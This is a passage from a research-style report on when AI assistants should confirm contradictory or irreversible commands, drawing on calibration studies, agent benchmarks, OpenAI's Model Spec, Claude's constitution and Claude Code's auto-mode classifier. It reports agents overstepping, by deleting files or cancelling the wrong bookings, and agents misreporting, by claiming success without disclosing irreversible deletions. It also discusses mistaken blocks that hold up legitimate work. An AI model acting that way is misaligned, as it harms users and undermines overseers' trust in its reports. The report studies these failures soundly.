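In a more realistic task, the model had to write code to read a data file without knowing the file's format. It could test a guess about the format first or run the code straight away, and Ding and colleagues varied the relative penalties for the two. They trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning, with these penalties included in its reward. It always tested the format first, whatever the penalties. A version that also received estimated probabilities for the possible formats learned to run the code immediately more often when the penalty for doing so was low. Average reward rose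 only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268.

These results favour giving an assistant explicit estimates over relying on training to teach it to weigh them. The threshold takes one line of arithmetic, so ordinary software can calculate it while the language model assesses the evidence.

Training can also let developers adjust how readily an assistant asks questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains assistants to maximise a reward that includes numerical penalties, which a developer supplies as part of the input. A developer could set a higher penalty for asking questions when a user finds typing difficult, without training a separate model.

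### Whether the confidence figures are good enough

The threshold formula needs an accurate probability that the instruction is a revision. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had five models report how confident they were in each action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request seemed. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated about animals but less so about diseases, where the stakes were higher.

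Recalibration can remove most of this error. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 points. Ding and colleagues reduced this gap to 2.9 points by fitting a curve that converted the model's stated confidence into the accuracy it had shown on earlier questions.

Whether 2.9 points is good enough depends on the action. Suppose the assistant overestimates the probability of a revision by $\delta$ and so obeys when it should hold back. The extra expected loss is at most

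$$\delta\,(L_s + L_r)$$

For a permanent deletion, with $L_s = 100$ and $L_r = 1$, an error of 2.9 points can raise the expected loss per instruction by as much as 2.9, nearly three times the loss from blocking a revision. With the recycle bin, where $L_s$ is about 1.5, the same error can raise it by at most 0.07. Recalibrated confidence would therefore be accurate enough for an assistant that moves folders to the bin, but not for one that permanently deletes them.

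Recalibration may also work less well for contradictions. Ding and colleagues could check every answer against a known fact, but a developer seldom learns what a user meant. An average error can also hide much larger errors near 99%, where the model decides whether to delete.

Matsnev's experiment also shows that a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Each model estimated how incomplete a request was and had to ask for clarification if the estimate reached a set threshold. When the threshold was raised from 0.25 to 0.75 on simulated household tasks, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions, and the share of incomplete requests it caught fell from 62% to 4%. The higher threshold was plainly better for DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, which still caught 98% while the share of its questions that were justified rose from 55% to 80%. Developers would have to repeat this test whenever they changed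 the underlying model.

Matsnev's instructions defined only three points on the scale: 0 for a complete request, 0.5 for one open detail and 1 for critical gaps. A developer can't use answers on such a scale to distinguish a 99% chance of a revision from a 99.8% chance, and that difference determines whether to ask about a permanent deletion or go ahead.

### Missing details and simulated users

Matsnev made requests incomplete by deleting words. A shopping request lost the colour or material, and "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The wording of these requests shows that something is missing. But "delete the 2024 photo folder" and "keep everything from 2024" are each complete, so a model that is excellent at detecting gaps could still flag neither message.

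Half of Matsnev's requests were incomplete, whereas the running example assumes that slips make up 5% of contradictions. GLM-4.7, the best model on the shopping tasks, caught 83% of incomplete requests, and 69% of its questions were justified. With the same error rates but only 5% of requests incomplete, about 11% of its questions would be justified, which would make them more annoying.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. They rewarded it for how much an exchange with the user raised its estimated probability of the user's true goal. In tests on simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel, it raised the agents' success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps on average.

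Training mattered more than the number of questions. In one comparison, the untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task and its success rate fell slightly, from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 questions and its success rate rose to 17.8%.

Two features of this method make it a poor fit for deletions. The reward measures how much the model learns about the goal, so a question that settles a trivial detail can score as high as one that prevents a disaster. The model also steps in only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result, which is a good time to ask what the customer wanted if a search has failed, but too late if the agent has permanently deleted something.

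Simulated users are also more reliable than real ones. The simulator in Matsnev's tests revealed the complete request whenever a model asked about an incomplete one. The stored answers in CAPTURE's benchmark were right 92% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also collected conversations from 40 real people over two to three weeks. But when they replayed these conversations and CAPTURE asked a question, it received the label the person had already given, which counted as correct by definition.

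A simulated user answers according to the goal it was given, but real people can approve a request without noticing what is wrong with it, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Experiments with simulated users can show whether a model asks at sensible moments, but they overstate how much its questions would protect real people.

Simulators can also mislead in training. Deng and colleagues warn that if a simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the model learns that vague questions work. They therefore used a stricter simulator that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

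### Irreversible commands

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested commands much like the one to delete the photo folder. In one, a user says "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", but the folder contains a file. Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks of this kind, such as deactivating the account of an employee who supposedly has no projects. On average, 27 older models that reliably acted when the user's claim was true did so 95% of the time, and they acted on false claims 28% of the time. The newest models tested, from the Claude and GPT families, never acted on a false claim.

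The user in these tasks has made a mistake rather than a slip, but the assistant's job is similar, since it has to notice that the instruction conflicts with something on record.

It made a large difference whether users said the folder was empty. When they only asked for the deletion, the older models went ahead 67% of the time, even though the folder contained something. This wasn't necessarily wrong, because these users hadn't claimed otherwise. But the difference suggests that a user's reasons are useful evidence when the assistant can check them. If someone writes "delete the 2024 folder, I've copied it to the other drive", the assistant can look at the other drive before deleting anything.

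In a second set of tasks, a user asks to cancel a flight booking under a name that matches two bookings. Zhao and colleagues varied what the assistant's search showed:

| What the search shows | Older models that cancel | Newest models that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| One booking, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
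| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both bookings | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were very good at following up a sign of trouble, but they acted almost as usual when there was none. In the photo folder case, the assistant must therefore be able to see the instruction to keep everything from 2024. If that instruction is no longer in its memory, even an excellent model will treat the deletion as routine.

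Two changes made the older models safer, but with different effects. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised cut the rate of cancelling from 54% to 9% when the search showed one booking but a count of two. It also made most models much less likely to cancel when only one booking existed. In signal detection terms, the added line raised the threshold, whereas longer reasoning improved the evidence. When one model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned for longer, it looked up the second booking more than 90% of the time, up from less than 10%. This reduced wrong cancellations without blocking the right ones, as the model cancelled in fewer than 5% of cases with two bookings and in nearly all cases with one.

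Zhao and colleagues also made the action reversible for 13 of the older models, by telling them it could be undone and giving them a tool to restore the earlier state. Models that had held back now acted more often, as they should under the threshold formula. But 11 of the 12 models that acted when the search gave a count of two told the user about the second booking in at most half of the cases. A user who doesn't know that the assistant may have cancelled the wrong flight has no reason to undo the cancellation, so $L_s$ falls much less than it should.

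Asking did not always prevent the error either. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, two of the newest models made 14 changes to an account after raising doubts about whose it was. None of the 14 followed an answer that settled the question, and in ten cases the customer's answer could not have settled it. A "yes" to "Is this your account?" may not distinguish the two customers, but a street address would.

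Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent should look or ask whenever an action rests on an unsettled claim, however unlikely a problem is, unless it can tell the user while the action can still be undone. This standard is stricter than the threshold formula, which lets the assistant act once the chance of an error is small enough. In practice the two often agree for irreversible actions, because looking something up takes the assistant only a moment and interrupts no one.

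*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of cases in which agents should hold off, describes a starker failure. The instruction began with making an archive copy of one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking for confirmation, and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. This single case doesn't show how often such failures happen, and the user may have meant the instruction, though few people would object to being asked before all their documents were deleted.

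No test has turned up that compares how models handle slips and revisions in a one-off irreversible command, but existing methods could supply most of one. Researchers could write matched pairs of conversations, as Li and colleagues did, in which a user says to keep everything from 2024 and later says to delete the 2024 folder. In one version, the user has been complaining about duplicates in the 2014 folder; in the other, the user has been looking through the 2024 photos. Researchers could then vary whether a backup exists and how busy the user is, and record whether the model deletes the folder, leaves it or asks. A model that applied the threshold formula would delete more readily when there was a backup and ask less often when the user was busy. The hardest part would be collecting real slips as a basis for the conversations, because a scripted slip contains only the clues its author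 thought to include.

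## Deployed assistants: published rules, usage records and incident reports

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models appear in many of these experiments, publish rules for how their assistants should treat instructions. These rules show where the companies want the threshold to be. Anthropic has also released figures on how people respond when its programming agent asks for permission, which give some idea of what happens in practice.

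### When a later message contradicts an earlier one

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). The company's fixed rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then those from the user. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. Both messages about the photos come from the user, so this rule favours deleting the folder. An assistant that always followed it would lose 5,000 per thousand contradictions.

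OpenAI chose the opposite default, doing nothing, for conflicts between its own top-level rules. Those rules mostly forbid things, so a model that does nothing rarely breaks them. But a user who gives a new order usually wants something done.

The Model Spec makes an exception for instructions the model suspects are mistaken, which it should set aside. The model should take special care if the user has left out a "not" or written something contradictory that suggests they "mistyped or misremembered something". "Mistyped" describes a slip, and "misremembered" describes a user who has forgotten the earlier instruction. In such cases, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards asking before it does anything potentially costly.

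How often the assistant asks depends on what counts as a sign of error. If any contradiction counts, it will ask all 1,000 users. With $k = 0.2$ and users who catch every slip, the loss is 200. If the assistant needs some further sign, such as the complaint about duplicates in the 2014 folder, it will ask only 68 users and obey the other 932, carrying out 20 slips. The loss is then about 2,014. Both assistants arguably follow the rule, but the second loses about ten times as much as the first.

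The condition that the action have serious consequences is more helpful. OpenAI also tells models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", so an assistant should open the 2024 folder without asking, even if it is unsure of the year, but ask before deleting it.

The assistant also has to detect the contradiction. If it is unclear whether a message follows on from earlier ones, the Model Spec favours treating the earlier context as still relevant, with some allowance for the time that has passed. That should cover a gap of an hour. But OpenAI notes that in very long ChatGPT conversations the software drops part of the history, and users may not know which parts the model can still access.

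### Side effects and the agreed scope

OpenAI recommends that agents minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding when a user's goals are unclear. In the notation used for reversibility, that is roughly $(1-p)qD$, where $1-p$ is the probability of a slip, $q$ is the chance that the photos are permanently lost, and $D$ is the damage if they are. An assistant that minimised only this quantity would never delete anything, since the user can always delete the folder later.

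OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models should balance such considerations against finishing the task quickly and effectively, and that the guidance is not "a single mechanical rule". One reason to leave room for judgement is that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. If it guesses wrongly about whether the photos have a backup, for example, a threshold calculated from that guess could be badly off.

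Nobody can tell from the rule whether a particular assistant asks often enough. One assistant might ask when the chance of a slip reaches 1% and another when it reaches 20%. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios for the Model Spec, but it covers as many rules as possible with few examples. To find an assistant's threshold, testers would need many versions of one scenario, with gradually stronger evidence of a slip.

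The Model Spec is more specific about how a model should act than about how sure it should be. A model should prefer steps it can undo itself over steps the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it should consider saving a copy of the current state or doing a trial run. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

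That user has not contradicted anything, so the example sets a cautious standard. That standard works well for promotional emails, which do little harm in an archive, but it would work badly for private photos on a laptop the user is about to sell, unless the assistant made clear that archiving leaves the files in place.

Agents that work on longer tasks must also stay within an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. Before booking a business trip, for instance, an assistant might confirm the dates, a budget of $4,000 and a time limit of 24 hours. Confirming such details at the start can replace many later questions. OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of confirming everything. In the model, too many questions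 reduce the catch rate.

The rules on scope complicate the photo folder case. An agent may go beyond its scope only if the user explicitly changes it. Suppose "keep everything from 2024" was a limit the user set before a long clean-up. "Delete the 2024 photo folder" might count as an explicit change, since it names the folder. But it doesn't mention the limit, and a user who had typed the wrong year would have written the same thing. An assistant that treats the first message as an ordinary instruction will let the second replace it, while one that treats it as a limit has good reason to ask. Developers could avoid the problem by having users mark the limits they want the agent to ask about before crossing.

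### The 2026 revision

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old one and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

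Users can now change the threshold themselves, because controlling side effects has gone from a fixed rule to a default that they can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change has some merit, since a user who writes "delete what I tell you to delete and don't check with me" has chosen a lower threshold and accepted the risk. Because the override has to be explicit, the assistant should not infer it from a few impatient replies.

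Under the new edition, a model may also point out that the user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction about what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". In the photo folder case, an assistant can mention that there are no other copies, but it can't keep the photos just because it expects the user to miss them. The earlier argument against paternalism led to the same limit.

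But the revision also gives the assistant more reasons to ask. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should check when it expects that the person might not endorse the request on reflection, which covers mistakes and rash decisions as well as slips. A designer who wants users to keep reading the questions about slips should have the assistant ask about mistakes and rash decisions only when the consequences are serious.

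Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. This should help the assistant recognize slips, since it may remember a clue such as the complaint about the 2014 folder. But Mowshowitz says context should not override the details of a request. The assistant may therefore ask "Did you mean 2014?", but it should not silently delete the 2014 folder instead.

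Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help a model with difficult cases. In March, OpenAI had said that its examples often use hard prompts near an important decision boundary. Such examples could largely replace a numerical threshold. For instance, a pair of conversations could differ in only one clue, with the assistant deleting in the first and asking a question in the second. That pair would show how much evidence OpenAI considers enough to act without asking.

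### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a holistic account of the values and behaviour the company wants and the reasons for them, and says it directly shapes the models through training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the Model Spec's on rules of action.

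Under the constitution, Claude should find the most plausible interpretation of a request, seek clarification when there is real ambiguity, and respect people's right to make their own decisions. On their own, these principles would lead Claude to delete the photo folder, because the words are clear and, at the 5% base rate, the user most plausibly meant them. An assistant that asked only in cases of real ambiguity might ask when it was 50% or 60% confident of the user's meaning but not at 95%, where a question before a permanent deletion is worth nearly twice as much.

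Under the constitution, Claude should also be especially cautious about destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. This implies that Claude can act on an ordinary request when its reading is only a little more likely to be right than wrong, but needs much more confidence before a destructive action, though the constitution doesn't specify how much. Claude still has to judge whether an action is destructive. Moving a folder of photos to a recycle bin isn't, as long as the user looks for them before the bin empties.

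Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of these rules. Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months in the future, and notes that training can never cover every situation that arises in real use.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company suggests that many people approve them by reflex, though it also says most of the requests are probably safe.

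The approval rate can't show how careless people are, because it combines the quality of the requests with the attention people give them. Let $s$ be the share of requests that users ought to reject, $c$ the share of those that they do reject, and $f$ the share of sound requests that they reject anyway. The overall rejection rate is

$$sc + (1-s)f$$

Very different situations produce the same 3%:

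| Requests that deserve rejection | Share of those rejected | Sound requests rejected | Bad requests approved, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 1% | 3% | 3% | about 10 |
| 22% | 13.6% | 0% | about 190 |

In the first two rows, users catch every bad request. In the third, they reject requests at random. The last row uses the 13.6% catch rate from the experiment with 1,053 testers and assumes that people never reject a sound request. More than a fifth of all requests would then have to be bad, which seems far too many. Real users probably reject some sound requests, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way.

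Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, since a plan is easier to understand than a line of code and people see fewer of them. But a plan also contains many decisions, and one objection is enough to reject it. If users objected to each step 3% of the time, independently of the others, they would reject a plan with 16 steps 39% of the time:

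$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

The difference between 3% and 39% could therefore arise even if people were equally attentive. A developer could separate the explanations by inserting the same harmless but obvious error into plans and single requests and comparing how often people notice it.

Even so, a plan is a good place to raise a contradiction. A step such as "Step 3: permanently delete the 2024 photos, which you asked me this morning to keep" shows the user both instructions before any work starts. The user also sees what the deletion is for, which may help them notice that the instruction names the wrong year.

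Clinicians get a similar stream of requests from hospital software, which warns them about possible problems with the drugs they order. They override a large share of these warnings, often with good reason, such as when a warning concerns two drugs that the patient has already taken together without trouble. An override rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, but hospitals can partly overcome it by having reviewers read the patient's record and judge whether each override was appropriate. A company could similarly ask a sample of users, soon after they approve a command, what they thought it would do.

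Many users have decided the questions aren't worth answering. Anthropic found that 62% of users had told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or had switched off permission requests altogether, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that users still allowed.

Switching them off isn't necessarily careless. If people catch only 13.6% of bad commands, a question with $k = 0.2$ is worth asking before a command with $L_s = 100$ only if the chance that the command is bad exceeds

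$$\frac{0.2}{0.136 \times 100} \approx 1.5\%$$

Most routine commands are presumably safer than that. But a user who turns off every request also loses the few that are worth answering.

### An automatic check instead of most questions

In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. In auto mode, a separate program called a classifier reviews each action. It tries to block actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own environment, and allows the rest.

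When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limits how long mistaken blocks can hold up a user's work.

The arrangement resembles the model's rule of asking when $L_s$ is large and acting when it is small. The classifier also considers what a command would destroy. If a command could discard unsaved changes to a project, the classifier first checks whether there are any. For the photo folder, the assistant could similarly check whether the folder is empty and whether another copy exists, without asking the user.

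Companies have found auto mode useful. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action. A block may have stopped something harmful or something the user wanted, so this figure doesn't support Anthropic's view that the classifier catches harmful actions without slowing down legitimate tasks. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This could be because they are interrupted less, or because the most active programmers adopted the mode first.

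To find out whether auto mode prevents harm, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

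Of the flagged sessions in which users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate for auto mode was 2.4%, and it was also lower than the rate for manual approval at every other severity the company tested.

The gap is large, but auto mode may not be the cause. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it did not assign sessions to the two modes at random. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people using it had chosen it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and some users may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work. In that case, sessions with manual approval would contain more serious harm even if the two methods were equally good at preventing it.

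Looking only at flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 24 sessions in each contained serious harm, all of which the safety system flagged. If the system flagged 1,000 sessions in auto mode and 381 with manual approval, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4% and 6.3%. The numbers of flagged and total sessions in each mode would show whether this happened.

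The per-session comparison may be biased against auto mode. Auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption, so each session may contain more actions and more chances to do harm. A per-action comparison could favour auto mode more strongly.

These figures don't measure executed slips. A user who types "delete the 2024 photo folder" has asked for the deletion, even if they meant something else. If Claude carried it out, the grading would count the lost photos as harm the user had requested. The classifier checks whether actions match the user's intent, and it could have the same problem if it accepts the typed instruction as proof of that intent. To catch a slip, it would also need access to the earlier instruction and would have to treat the conflict as a reason for doubt.

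### What an unwanted deletion costs

Incidents in which an agent mistakenly deletes something are weak evidence of how often people misspeak, but they help to estimate $L_s$ realistically, because a user who loses a folder needs the same files back whether the agent misunderstood the request or the user typed the wrong name.

In the Baude incident of 2026, an assistant that was only supposed to renumber pages deleted a syllabus and a year of notes. Both were reportedly still in the file history. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so asking "Delete these notes?" would almost certainly have prevented it. But a user who has just typed a deletion command expects such a question and may say yes without reading it.

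To compare the loss with a blocked revision, suppose that repeating a request takes 30 seconds, restoring the notes takes an hour and rewriting them would take 100 hours. On these invented figures, restoring the notes takes 120 times as long as repeating a request, and rewriting them would take 12,000 times as long.

| State of the file history | $L_s$ | Threshold without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Always works | 120 | 99.2% |
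| Fails once in 20 cases | 714 | 99.86% |
| Does not exist | 12,000 | 99.99% |

On this scale, the figure of 100 in the photo folder example equals only 50 minutes of the user's time. That is reasonable for files that somebody can restore with some effort, but much too low for a year of work with no other copy. The table also shows that the expected loss is six times as large with a backup that fails 5% of the time as with a perfect backup.

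Anthropic says auto mode stopped two incidents inside the company. Both show what can happen when there is nothing to restore. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs on a shared cluster of computers. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. How much work this would have destroyed depends on when each job last saved its progress. If 300 chips had been running for ten hours since the last save, the company would have lost 3,000 chip-hours of work. With hourly saves, it would have lost at most 300.

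In the other incident, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. No backup could have helped, because the harm would have come from other people reading or copying the report. The company could have taken the report down but could not have been sure nobody had kept a copy.

Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the benefits of its product. The classifier stopped both actions, so the losses are estimates of what would have happened. The examples still show why a designer shouldn't use one value of $L_s$ for every command that deletes or publishes something.

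### Finding executed slips in the records

No documented case has turned up in which a deployed assistant carried out a user's own slip, but this is weak evidence that such cases are rare. A user whose agent deletes files without being asked has a grievance and a log to support it. If the user named the wrong folder, the log shows that the assistant followed a clear instruction. The user may be embarrassed and tell no one, and the company has no obvious reason to investigate.

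Developers could look for these cases by adapting the search that Adelman and colleagues used to find orders for the wrong patient. A user who deletes the 2024 folder, restores it within a few minutes and then deletes the 2014 folder has probably made a slip. One who restores the folder and deletes nothing else may have changed their mind again. The developer could ask a sample of these users what happened, preferably on the same day, to estimate how often the pattern indicates a slip.

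The same logs could reveal blocked revisions. If an assistant leaves a folder alone and the user repeats the instruction a minute later, the user probably meant it the first time. Dividing the number of confirmed slips by the number of contradictory instructions would give a minimum for the base rate of slips. The 5% rate used for the thousand contradictions is an assumption with no measurement behind it.

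Searching usage records for restored folders would give only a minimum count of slips, because the user has to notice the slip and be able to restore the folder. The search would find the most slips in systems with a recycle bin, where they do the least damage. After a permanent deletion there is no restoration to find, so developers would have to rely on complaints, support requests and interviews.
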